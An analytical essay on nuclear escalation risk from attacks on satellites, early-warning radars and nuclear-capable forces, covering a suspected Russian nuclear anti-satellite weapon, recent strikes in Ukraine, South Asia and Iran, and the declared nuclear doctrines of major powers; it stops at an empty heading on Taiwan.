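Russia launched Cosmos 2553 in early February 2022, a few weeks before it invaded Ukraine. The satellite orbits about 2,000 km up, where radiation is strong and, according to an American official, no other spacecraft operates. InternetUA's *«Фізику не підробиш». Як учений зі США пропонує знайти російську ядерну зброю* (2026) recounts the dispute over its purpose. Russia's defence ministry said the satellite was testing equipment under radiation. Mallory Stewart of the US State Department replied in 2024 that the radiation there was too weak for the accelerated tests Russia described. American intelligence suspected that the satellite carried no warhead but was testing parts for a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. By the end of 2024, the tracking company LeoLabs had concluded with high confidence that the satellite was tumbling out of control.

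The White House said publicly in February 2024 that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, and officials described it as nuclear. The DIA repeated the assessment in October 2026 and warned of a "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites" (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). On 23 November, German media reported that a satellite called Sputnik-S already existed near Moscow with its warhead, and that Russia could launch it within 60 days. The Kremlin dismissed the story the same day, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026). Zoria (2026), in *Washington warned of a Russian nuclear satellite in 2024*, reports that NATO allies had heard of a possible launch in December. The German government took the warnings "very seriously" but cautioned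 against excessive nervousness, according to the dpa report *Atomwaffen*.

Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole (2026), in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, that the evidence was "extremely thin". He also argued that keeping a warhead in orbit is "not the best way" to set off a nuclear explosion in space, which the United States and the Soviet Union both did around 1962 by launching warheads on missiles. Keeping one in orbit would also violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Two years of consistent American assessments make a Russian development programme fairly likely. The claim about an imminent launch is weaker, since it comes from anonymous sources describing intelligence that nobody outside government can examine.

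The effects of such a weapon are less in doubt. In 1962 the American test Starfish Prime exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above the Pacific, creating an artificial radiation belt that disabled about a third of the satellites then in orbit. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton recently modelled a one-megaton explosion about 480 km above the South Atlantic. Cole reports that in the simulation, repeated passes through the resulting belt disabled about 98 per cent of the satellites within a week, and about 20 collisions occurred within two years.

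The explosion would weaken one remedy for entanglement, Fetter and Sankaran's constellations of small satellites, because an attacker could disable most of those in low orbit without aiming at any of them. The United States is also building low-orbit satellites to track gliders, so its defense against hypersonic weapons could depend on the satellites most exposed to such an explosion. The large warning satellites in geostationary orbit would be much safer from an explosion near the Earth.

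If Russia did launch Sputnik-S, outside observers could not easily confirm that it carried a warhead, although a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has proposed a method. In a crisis, Washington might have to choose between leaving a possible nuclear weapon in orbit and attacking a satellite that Moscow called a scientific instrument.

### Deterrence, lack of need or luck?

Russia has had both the means and a reason to attack American satellites. It destroyed one of its own satellites in 2021, and Ukrainian forces rely on American satellites for communications, images and navigation. At a UN meeting in September 2022, Russia threatened commercial satellites, which Raju calls the first explicit threat of this kind by a party to a conflict. But as far as is publicly known, its attacks have been limited to jamming and hacking.

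Fear of retaliation probably contributed to Russia's restraint. Some experts argue that "fear of the unknown response" makes states reluctant to attack important satellites, and Washington's nuclear threat of 2018 may have added to that fear. But missiles would have done Russia little good. More than 13,000 satellites operate in low orbit, so even a hundred successful shots would destroy less than 1% of them, and the debris would endanger Russian and Chinese satellites too. Jamming and hacking didn't give Russia everything it wanted either, since Starlink, the network Ukrainian troops use most, reportedly withstood Russian interference well. If Russia is building a nuclear weapon to use against such networks, a lack of useful weapons may explain its restraint better than deterrence does.

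Another possible explanation for Russia's restraint in Ukraine is that the war is conventional. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) finds that Moscow has long regarded the destruction of American satellites as part of its plan for nuclear war. That plan also makes the original Baltic scenario more dangerous, because American officers who knew about it would have good reason to expect Russia to use nuclear weapons next.

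Luck played a larger part in the false alarms. In 1983 the outcome depended partly on which officer was on duty and on the faulty system showing only a few missiles. Nobody knows whether another officer would have passed the alarm to his superiors, or whether the Soviet leadership would have believed it.

None of these explanations has been tested in the hardest case, a war between nuclear-armed states that have missile-warning satellites. The United States, Russia and China have not fought one another since they acquired such satellites, and India and Pakistan, which have fought, don't have any. This is the simplest reason why there is no public record of any state attacking a nuclear-armed opponent's warning satellites in war, though Ukraine has struck ground radars that warn Russia of missile attack.

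## Recent wars in which nuclear-related forces and sites were hit

On 22 May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked a ballistic missile warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Later that month, Ukraine targeted another with drones near Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. In 2025, Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers. India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases the same year. The United States and Israel bombed Iran in 2025 and again in 2026, and Iran hit American radars in the second war. None of these attacks led to the use of nuclear weapons. These conflicts are the closest we have to a test of theories of inadvertent escalation, though none was a war between major powers.

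### The radars at Armavir and Orsk

According to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024), satellite images showed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir. Images of Orsk showed signs of fire but no visible damage to the radar. Ukrainian officials gave a conventional military reason for the attacks, saying that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south and tracked their drones and missiles.

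Much of this is doubtful because of the Earth's curvature. Armavir is about 540 km from the middle of Crimea, so a radar there can't detect anything over central Crimea below roughly 20 km, and drones and aircraft fly lower than that. According to James Acton's calculations, which Liang reports, the station's one plausible conventional use was detecting ballistic missiles fired at targets in a narrow part of southern Ukraine that includes Crimea. Ukraine had started firing American-supplied ballistic missiles at Crimea five weeks earlier, so it had some reason to attack Armavir. The Orsk radar faces Kazakhstan, and Acton thought it was even less likely to help Russia shoot down Ukrainian weapons.

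The incidental attacks that Acton describes have a good conventional military reason. The conventional reason for the strike at Orsk was so weak that a Russian officer might well have looked for another one. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that the United States might have known about the strikes or even directed them. Washington in fact complained to Kyiv, and an American official said that damage to the radars could hurt strategic stability between Russia and the United States.

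Moscow's public reaction was mild. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, accused the United States of acting irresponsibly and warned of an "asymmetrical response" to the strikes. There is no public sign that Russia put its nuclear forces on higher alert. This is only slight evidence against the theory of misinterpreted warning, because both stations face south, away from the Arctic route that American intercontinental missiles would take, and Russia still had its other radars and its satellites. Outsiders also don't know what Russian officers believed in the first hours after the attack.

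### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian bomber bases, including some in Siberia and the Arctic. Wan writes that the drones, which relied partly on AI, reportedly cost at most a few thousand dollars each. At that price, all 117 probably cost less than $1 million in total, while the damage they did was estimated at $7 billion.

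The number of aircraft destroyed is disputed. The Security Service of Ukraine claims in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that it hit 41 aircraft and damaged most of them beyond repair. Wan estimates that the attack disabled 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers, but the figure comes from Pravda.ru, a Russian news site that is a weak source for such a count.

Satellite images support it. The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* identified three destroyed Tu-95MS and four destroyed Tu-22M3 bombers at Belaya, in Siberia. At Olenya, in the far north, Janes counted four more Tu-95MS and a transport aircraft. The total of 11 bombers matches the one in Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025). The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* counts 15 aircraft destroyed in satellite images and up to 23 affected in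 drone footage. Much of the disagreement is probably over whether to count aircraft that were hit but not destroyed. American officials quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* thought the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11.

Ukraine had a conventional reason to attack these aircraft, because they fire the cruise missiles that hit its cities. But they can also carry nuclear weapons, so Ukraine destroyed part of Russia's nuclear force as well. Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers openly called for one, but the government did not. Donald Trump said after a phone call with Vladimir Putin that Russia would have to respond, and on 6 June Russia fired a large number of conventional missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities.

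Schelling's comparison between striking first and waiting suggests why Russia could show this restraint. Liang cites an estimate that Russia had 52 Tu-95MS bombers in service, so it lost about 13 per cent of them. Russia carries most of its long-range nuclear weapons on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not hit, so its ability to retaliate was almost unchanged. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons to use in a follow-up attack.

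The operation could have started a crisis between Russia and the United States if Moscow had believed that Washington supported it. Ukraine reportedly did not tell Washington in advance, but Russia could not be sure of that. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows for nuclear use against a non-nuclear state that attacks with a nuclear power's support.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May fired missiles at what it called terrorist bases there. The two sides then exchanged drone and missile attacks. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan fired missiles at Indian bases the same day, and a ceasefire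 followed within hours.

Nobody has shown that India was aiming at Pakistan's nuclear command. Nur Khan is also a hub for military transport aircraft, which is reason enough to attack it in a conventional war. But a Pakistani officer would have had to consider both explanations for the strike. Pakistan's reaction came closer to a nuclear signal than anything else in these conflicts. The military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied that one was scheduled. The announcement may have been a deliberate signal to Washington and Delhi, a routine precaution or the result of confusion.

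Cyber operations seem to have mattered less than claims about them. According to Pakistani reports, a cyber attack had shut down about 70 per cent of India's power grid, but the Indian government called this false. Wan writes that mainstream broadcasters on both sides carried AI-generated stories of captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets. India's chief of defence staff said the armed forces had spent about 15 per cent of their time countering fake news.

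One rumour was that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, the kind of story that Hersman worries about. India denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. Wan thinks that the disinformation could easily have led to a longer war and possibly a direct nuclear confrontation. That is hard to judge, but Pakistan's leaders could find out from their own officers whether India had hit a storage site, so the rumour was mostly a problem for the public.

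### Iran's enrichment plants

An enrichment plant produces uranium for reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, for nuclear weapons. Bombing a plant may delay a country's first weapon, but the country has no nuclear deterrent yet for the attack to weaken. The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites therefore provide very little evidence about crisis instability.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for 12 days, and on 21 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at Al-Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. According to Trump, Iran warned the United States beforehand. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* interprets the warning as an attempt to prevent further escalation.

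American cyber operators helped with the June attack. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) cites officials who said the operation helped stop Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at American aircraft. Breaking into military systems at the fortified nuclear sites would have been harder, so the operators attacked a device elsewhere on a connected network. This fits Lindsay's view that gaining access is the main obstacle, but shows that an attacker may be able to get around it.

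The second war also began with American and Israeli strikes, on 28 February 2026. In a Pentagon briefing reproduced in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), General Dan Caine called Cyber Command and Space Command the "first movers". They began by "blinding Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond", and American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

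This opening carried little nuclear risk against Iran, but against Russia or China it could set off the crisis instability that Acton describes. Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy expert quoted by The Record, welcomes the routine use of cyber operations alongside conventional ones but would not generalise from Iran and Venezuela to a conflict with China. Military planners may be less cautious because they have seen the method work several times.

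The bombing also left inspectors knowing less about Iran's programme. The 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan that the IAEA has never inspected, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). In March 2026 the IAEA confirmed new damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz. *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (Reuters, 2026) reported in June that the two sides had signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war and that inspections would go ahead. Five months later, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025.

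This matters more for arms-race stability than for crisis stability. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues that Iran's strategy of using its nearness to a bomb as leverage risked provoking the attack it was meant to prevent, and that the 2025 strikes proved the strategy a failure. Other governments could conclude that a half-built deterrent is worse than none, or that they should finish the weapon quickly and in secret.

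### Iranian attacks on American radars

Iran's retaliation in 2026 is more relevant to the theories than the bombing of its plants. Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked the sensors of a nuclear-armed country, apparently to help more of its conventional missiles get through. This is very close to what Acton calls an incidental attack.

ABC News' *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (2026) found that Iranian drones or missiles had hit at least 10 radar sites in the first weeks of the war. The most important was the site in Qatar of an AN/FPS-132, a large fixed radar that gives early warning of ballistic missiles. Satellite images from 3 March show debris from one of the radar's three faces and water left by firefighters. According to Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar*, Qatar's defence ministry confirmed that the radar had been a target,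 and the other two faces may still have worked. Ground photographs that appeared in April suggested worse damage, but The Aviationist (2026) could not tell from them whether the radar was operating. Iran says it used a missile, while Ynetnews cites assessments that the weapon was probably a drone.

Damage to the radar is therefore well established, but its military effect is uncertain. The share of missiles and drones that got through the defences of the United Arab Emirates rose from about 5 to 25 per cent on 10 March. Iran had hit two radar sites there more than a week earlier, so the lost radars are at best part of the explanation. American satellite companies made independent checks harder by restricting their images of the region, partly at the US government's request. A Washington Post analysis, republished as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than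 reported* (2026), relied largely on images released by Iranian media, which reporters compared with European satellite data. It counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American sites, including satellite communications sites and an airborne command aircraft.

Washington continued its conventional bombing and gave no public sign of fearing a nuclear attack. It had little reason to fear one, since Iran had no nuclear weapons and the radars that watch for missiles aimed at North America are elsewhere. But the Qatar radar has more than a regional role. The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* describes it as related to the strategic warning radars in the United States, Greenland and Britain, and says that Washington treats it as part of a global missile-defence network. The Washington Post also reported that Russia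 had given Iran intelligence for targeting American forces. If American officials had suspected that Moscow was choosing the radars as targets for its own purposes, they would have found the same damage much more threatening.

Israel, which doesn't confirm that it has nuclear weapons, may have faced a similar problem. Iranian state television said that Iran's navy had sent drones against missile-defence radars at Sdot Micha, an Israeli air base, but The War Zone could not confirm this. Outside analysts believe that Israel also keeps nuclear-capable Jericho missiles at the base. A raid meant only for the radars could therefore have looked like an attack on Israel's nuclear force.

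### Why none of these wars turned nuclear

| What was attacked | Did the attacker have nuclear weapons? | The target's link to its owner's nuclear forces | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning radars at Armavir and Orsk, 2024 | No | Warn Russia of missiles from the south | Warning of an "asymmetrical response" |
| Russian bombers, 2025 | No | Carry part of Russia's nuclear force | Conventional strikes on cities |
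| Pakistani air bases, 2025 | Yes | Unclear, though one is near the nuclear headquarters | Conventional strikes, an ambiguous nuclear signal and a ceasefire |
| Iranian nuclear sites, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | None, since Iran has no nuclear weapons | Conventional missiles and drones |
| Early-warning radar in Qatar, 2026 | No | Mostly regional, with some role in global missile defence | Continued conventional bombing |

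One explanation is that the firebreak between conventional and nuclear weapons held. Russia, Pakistan and the United States all kept to conventional weapons after attacks that the theories describe as dangerous, as we would expect if there is a strong taboo against nuclear use. But a second firebreak, which Hersman describes around nuclear forces and warning systems, did not hold. Ukraine attacked both within about a year, and American objections to the first attack did not prevent the second. If the taboo alone is preventing nuclear use, attackers are relying on it more heavily than they used to.

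Another explanation is that most of the attackers could not have disarmed their opponents. Ukraine could damage a radar or burn a few bombers, but it could not destroy Russia's ability to retaliate, and Iran could not destroy that of the United States. Crisis instability theory would therefore not have predicted nuclear use in either case. This explanation seems to account for more than the firebreak does, at least for Russia and the United States.

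It doesn't explain the restraint of India and Pakistan, which could each do the other terrible damage. But their fighting lasted only four days, and India hit air bases and, as far as is known, no nuclear weapons. The conflict shows that a nuclear power can strike another's air bases without causing a nuclear war. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a longer campaign that kept wearing down Pakistan's radars, aircraft and communications.

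Careful leadership also helped. Iran gave notice of its strike on Al-Udeid in 2025, and Pakistan and India accepted a ceasefire when both could claim success. But leaders who are careful in a limited war may be less so when they think they are losing a big one. In 2026 Iran hit barracks across the region, and one investigator who studied the images thought Iran meant to cause mass casualties. The players in Schneider and colleagues' wargame also became less cautious as the stakes rose.

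Four conflicts may also be too few to show anything. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of nuclear use in such a war at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. The first would expect four wars to pass without nuclear use 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), and the second 99.6 per cent of the time. An observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the second by only about 60 to 40, even though one estimate is a hundred times the other.

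A low risk of nuclear use in each war can also add up. *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption* (Haggag, 2026) reports that the number of armed conflicts between states rose from three in 2024 to six in 2025. Only some of these involved nuclear powers. But if one war a year carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in 20 years would be about 33 per cent.

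### The crises that nobody can study

Every crisis since 1945 has ended without nuclear use, which distorts what researchers can learn from these crises. Suppose that governments handle 50 crises carefully, each with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, and 50 recklessly, each with a 20 per cent chance. On average, 49.5 of the careful crises and 40 of the reckless ones would end without nuclear war. A historian who studied only these crises would see many reckless governments come to no harm and might conclude that recklessness hardly matters, even though it made nuclear war twenty times as likely.

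This bias, which philosophers call an observation selection effect, is nearly complete for a war that destroyed most of civilisation. Such a war would leave few historians to record it, so people looking back will almost always find none in their past, however likely it was. The bias is much weaker for a single nuclear strike, because many people would survive to study it. The absence of limited nuclear use since 1945 is therefore evidence that governments are reluctant to start a nuclear exchange, but the absence of all-out war is weaker evidence of how likely an exchange is to stop once it has begun.

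Attackers also choose which targets to hit. The United States disabled Iran's sensors partly because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and it has never tried to do the same to China. If governments attack only where they expect no serious retaliation, the record will consist mostly of the safer attacks, and its low rate of escalation can't be applied to the ones they avoided. Governments may apply it to those attacks anyway. After Armavir, Ukrainian planners had reason to think that Russia would tolerate an attack on its bombers, and they were right. But planners who go a little further after each success will learn where the limit is only when an attack provokes escalation.

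Better evidence about existing cases would help more than additional cases of the same kind. For example, records might show that Pakistan's prime minister called the disputed meeting because officers feared for the nuclear arsenal, and that they moved warheads or launchers that day. The conflict would then be evidence of crisis instability, even though it ended in a ceasefire. If the records instead showed that the announcement was meant only to hurry American mediators, the conflict would be an example of bargaining.

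## Doctrines and weapons programmes of the nuclear-armed states

Archives that would show what leaders feared in recent crises may stay closed for decades, but nuclear-armed states publish statements about when they might use nuclear weapons. Most leave open a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack, and the United States, Russia and North Korea have specifically mentioned attacks on nuclear command systems. Weapons programmes are also evidence, and they are harder to fake because building missiles costs far more than publishing a statement.

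### American policy since 2018

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* limits nuclear use to "extreme circumstances", as the 2010 review did, but adds that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples include attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". A conventional missile that hit the radar at Fylingdales or malware that shut down a warning satellite would fit this description.

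Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defence secretary, said the new wording only clarified an old policy and was "stabilizing", according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, considers the added sentences unprecedented because they greatly widened what counts as extreme. Shanahan was right that Washington had never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. The threat might also deter a government considering blinding American satellites. It is less useful against an attacker who doesn't know that a network has a nuclear role.

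Four years later, the Biden administration dropped the list of examples. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The Pentagon did not say which attacks it meant. An attack that disabled nuclear command would probably qualify, since few non-nuclear attacks could have larger consequences, but a brief attack on one shared satellite might not.

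The administration also considered two stricter policies: a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and a declaration that their sole purpose is to deter or answer nuclear attack. It rejected both because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage", especially to some vulnerable allies. The same review warns that advances in cyber, space and other non-nuclear weapons will probably create "complex and unpredictable pathways for conflict escalation". The Pentagon therefore acknowledged the danger of combined effects, but also cited some of the same technologies as a reason to keep the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attack.

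The second Trump administration has kept the official wording but is changing the plans behind it. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, described a review that would give the president more limited nuclear options. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that neither made clear whether the new weapons would be used to start a nuclear exchange or only to respond to one.

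### Russia's principles of 2020 and 2024

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the official English version of a text Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November 2024, lists five conditions that would make nuclear use possible. One is enemy action against critical state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". This wording is broad enough to cover a cyber operation as well as a bombing. Russia had used almost the same clause in 2020, so the clause was not a reaction to the war in Ukraine.

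Under Russia's 2020 doctrine, a conventional attack had to threaten "the very existence of the state" to permit a nuclear response, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* notes. Since 2024 it has been enough for the attack to create a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The doctrine also permits a nuclear response if Russia has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic vehicles and they cross its border, even if none of them carries nuclear weapons.

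Russia's list of conditions for nuclear use does not include attacks on satellites. Russia does include an opponent's anti-satellite weapons, missile defences and hypersonic weapons among the risks that nuclear deterrence should neutralise, but this is much weaker than making them a condition for nuclear use. One Russian official could argue that a warning satellite is critical infrastructure, but another could reply that ground radars would still allow Russia to retaliate. In the reversed Baltic scenario, where the United States blinds Russian satellites, the doctrine would allow a nuclear response without requiring one.

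Russia also now treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. The Belfer Center describes this as an attempt to deter Western governments from helping Ukraine. *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024) reports that officials from several ministries had spent a year on the analysis behind the changes. The revision was therefore more than an improvised threat, although its main purpose may still be to frighten.

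### China's unconditional pledge

China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". The pledge has no exception for a conventional attack on China's nuclear missiles, warning radars or command posts. The government repeated the pledge in the same terms in its 2019 defence white paper, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* recorded.

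In May 2025 China published its first white paper devoted to national security. The government released it with only a short English abstract, according to Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*. Wan finds that the white paper refers only indirectly to "unpredictable risks and challenges" and does not thoroughly address escalation across domains.

A second white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), followed in November. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls it the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years. In the white paper, the government repeats the pledge and says that it is improving "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response".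 A country needs early warning and rapid response to launch on warning. Beijing could argue that such a launch is consistent with its pledge, because the enemy has already fired. But if the alarm were false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons, even though its leaders believed they were keeping the pledge.

### Where the other nuclear powers differ

North Korea has made the most explicit threat. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers the command system. It also allows nuclear use if North Korea judges that an attack, even a non-nuclear one, is imminent. Wan notes that the law also threatens non-nuclear states that act "in collusion" with a nuclear-armed one. If North Korea's actual orders match the law, a cyber attack meant to prevent a North Korean launch could cause one. Gartzke and Lindsay worried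 most about intrusions that the victim fails to notice, but under this law a detected intrusion would be dangerous too.

Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their non-proliferation obligations. Since 2021 it has reserved the right to review that promise if emerging technologies could have an effect comparable to weapons of mass destruction. France says it would use nuclear weapons only to protect its vital interests, which it deliberately leaves undefined, and keeps the option of a single nuclear strike as a final warning. Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, because it relies on them to offset India's larger conventional forces. It claims "full-spectrum" deterrence, without saying whether that includes deterring attacks on satellites or computer networks.

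| Text | Nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack? | Attack on nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Possible after a "significant" strategic attack | Named as an example |
| United States, 2022 | Possible in a "narrow range" of cases | Not named |
| Russia, 2020 | Possible if the state's existence is at stake | Named as a condition |
| Russia, 2024 | Possible after a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territory | Named as a condition |
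| China, 2025 | Ruled out | No exception to the pledge |
| North Korea, 2022 | Possible, even before the attack | Automatic nuclear strike |

### What Russian and Chinese experts write

Writing by officers and scholars gives some idea of the assumptions behind the official texts. In *Entanglement*, a 2017 Carnegie volume, the Russian contributors describe a military literature preoccupied with "air-space war", in which the United States opens with a huge attack by conventional precision weapons. The condition about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles and drones closely matches this fear. A Russian officer familiar with this literature might see a limited American raid on air defences as the first wave of a much larger attack.

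Chinese experts doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, but are confident that a conventional war with the United States would stay conventional, according to *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), a study by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel based on Chinese-language writing and interviews with Chinese strategists. The two beliefs support each other, since leaders who expect any nuclear use to end in disaster have good reason to think that both sides will avoid it. Cunningham and Fravel warn that this confidence could make Chinese leaders slow to notice that a conventional war was turning into a nuclear crisis.

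Cunningham's book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) explains why China might attack systems that matter for nuclear war. Most states that face a stronger or nuclear-armed opponent threaten nuclear use or try to build a conventional force that can win outright. After crises with the United States exposed its weakness, China instead turned to cyber operations, anti-satellite weapons and accurate conventional missiles, an approach Cunningham calls "strategic substitution". These weapons let China pressure an opponent without making nuclear threats that few people would believe.

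Chinese planners may therefore see attacking a satellite as an alternative to nuclear escalation, while the United States has publicly listed such attacks as a possible reason for it. This difference could lead to nuclear escalation even if both sides understood the technology. The American plan for more limited nuclear options creates a similar problem. Colby hopes these options could keep a nuclear exchange small, but the Chinese experts in the 2019 study doubted that it would stay small.

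This research is limited because the people who write in open publications don't decide when China uses nuclear weapons, and much of the writing predates the country's nuclear build-up. In 2022 the Pentagon expected that a larger and more varied arsenal could let Beijing adopt new strategies, including limited first use. There is little public evidence that China has done so, but a study of older writing can't rule it out.

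### Declared conditions and actual decisions

Since 2024, events have arguably met several of Russia's published conditions for nuclear use, but Russia has not used nuclear weapons. The first condition is reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles at Russian territory, and it does not specify what the missiles carry. Ukraine fired American-supplied ballistic missiles into Russia on the day Putin approved the new principles containing these conditions. Russia's best-known response came two days later, when it fired the Oreshnik with a conventional payload. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night, which closely resembles the massive launch described in the fifth condition.

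There is a similar gap between American policy and practice. The early-warning radar that Iran hit in Qatar in 2026 is the kind of system that the 2018 review named, but Washington continued to fight a conventional war. These cases show that the lists describe what a government might do but give little indication of how likely it is to do it. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, a bulletin from the Polish research institute PISM, interpreted the 2024 revision as an attempt to intimidate NATO and found no greater danger of nuclear use in Ukraine. That judgement has held up well so far.

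The United States and Russia are deliberately vague about when they would use nuclear weapons. In 2018 the Pentagon wrote that it would "retain some ambiguity" about what might lead to a nuclear response. Russia's principles include "uncertainty for a potential adversary" about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. An opponent that knew the exact threshold would know how far it could safely go. Vagueness may therefore discourage attacks just below the threshold, but it also means an opponent can cross it by mistake.

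China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is clear, but outsiders can't verify a promise about a future decision, and a leader could abandon it within minutes. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks readers who hoped for detailed transparency about China's arsenal and strategy were never likely to get it. The pledge is still some evidence of Chinese thinking, because it has lasted six decades and because China built forces suited to retaliation for most of that time. The second reason weakens as those forces change.

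Even sincere statements of doctrine may not guide decisions in a crisis. Officials write them in peacetime, through months of bargaining between ministries, and a president is free to ignore them. Military plans, which governments keep secret, may matter more because they determine which options are ready when a president asks for them.

### From missile defence to gliders and silos

Many Russian and Chinese officials explain their new weapons as answers to American missile defence. The Russian scholar Stefanovich (2025) summarises this action–reaction argument in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*: the United States developed missile defences without limits, Russia built new delivery vehicles to get past them, and Washington then used those vehicles to justify its own nuclear programmes. The sequence continued in January 2025, when President Trump ordered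 a much larger missile shield and cited opponents' new missiles as a reason.

The history of Avangard partly supports this. Soviet engineers began work on such a glider in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan was promoting a space-based missile shield, and Russia continued the project after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. But existing American defences can't explain the project, because even if all 44 interceptors each hit a warhead, about 1,500 of the warheads New START allowed Russia would get through. Russia must have been worried about future defences, or about a first strike that left it with only a few dozen weapons.

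China had a better reason to worry about the defences that already existed. Suppose that ten Chinese warheads survive a first strike and fly without decoys. If the United States fires four interceptors at each, and each interceptor has an independent 55 per cent chance of success, the chance of stopping all ten is

(1 − 0.45⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 66 per cent

If 100 warheads survive, at least 56 get through, however well the interceptors work. Decoys could achieve much the same result for less money, but a government can't test its decoys against the real defence and may prefer more missiles.

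The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and a little over 600 in 2024, and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Stockholm institute SIPRI put the 2020 figure at about 320, so the growth may be less steep than the Pentagon estimated. Satellite images published in 2021 showed about 320 new missile silos in three fields in China. In early 2025, according to SIPRI, Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile and the United States about 3,700, and neither total was rising quickly. The growth in numbers was therefore mostly Chinese, while Russia and the United States replaced old weapons with new ones.

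Missile defence does not explain the timing of China's rapid expansion well. The United States began deploying its interceptors in 2004, but the expansion became visible only around 2020, and Golden Dome came later. The threat to Chinese weapons from better American sensors and accurate conventional missiles may have mattered more. China's early-warning programme and new silos would help counter that threat as well as missile defence.

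### Taiwan, status and domestic politics

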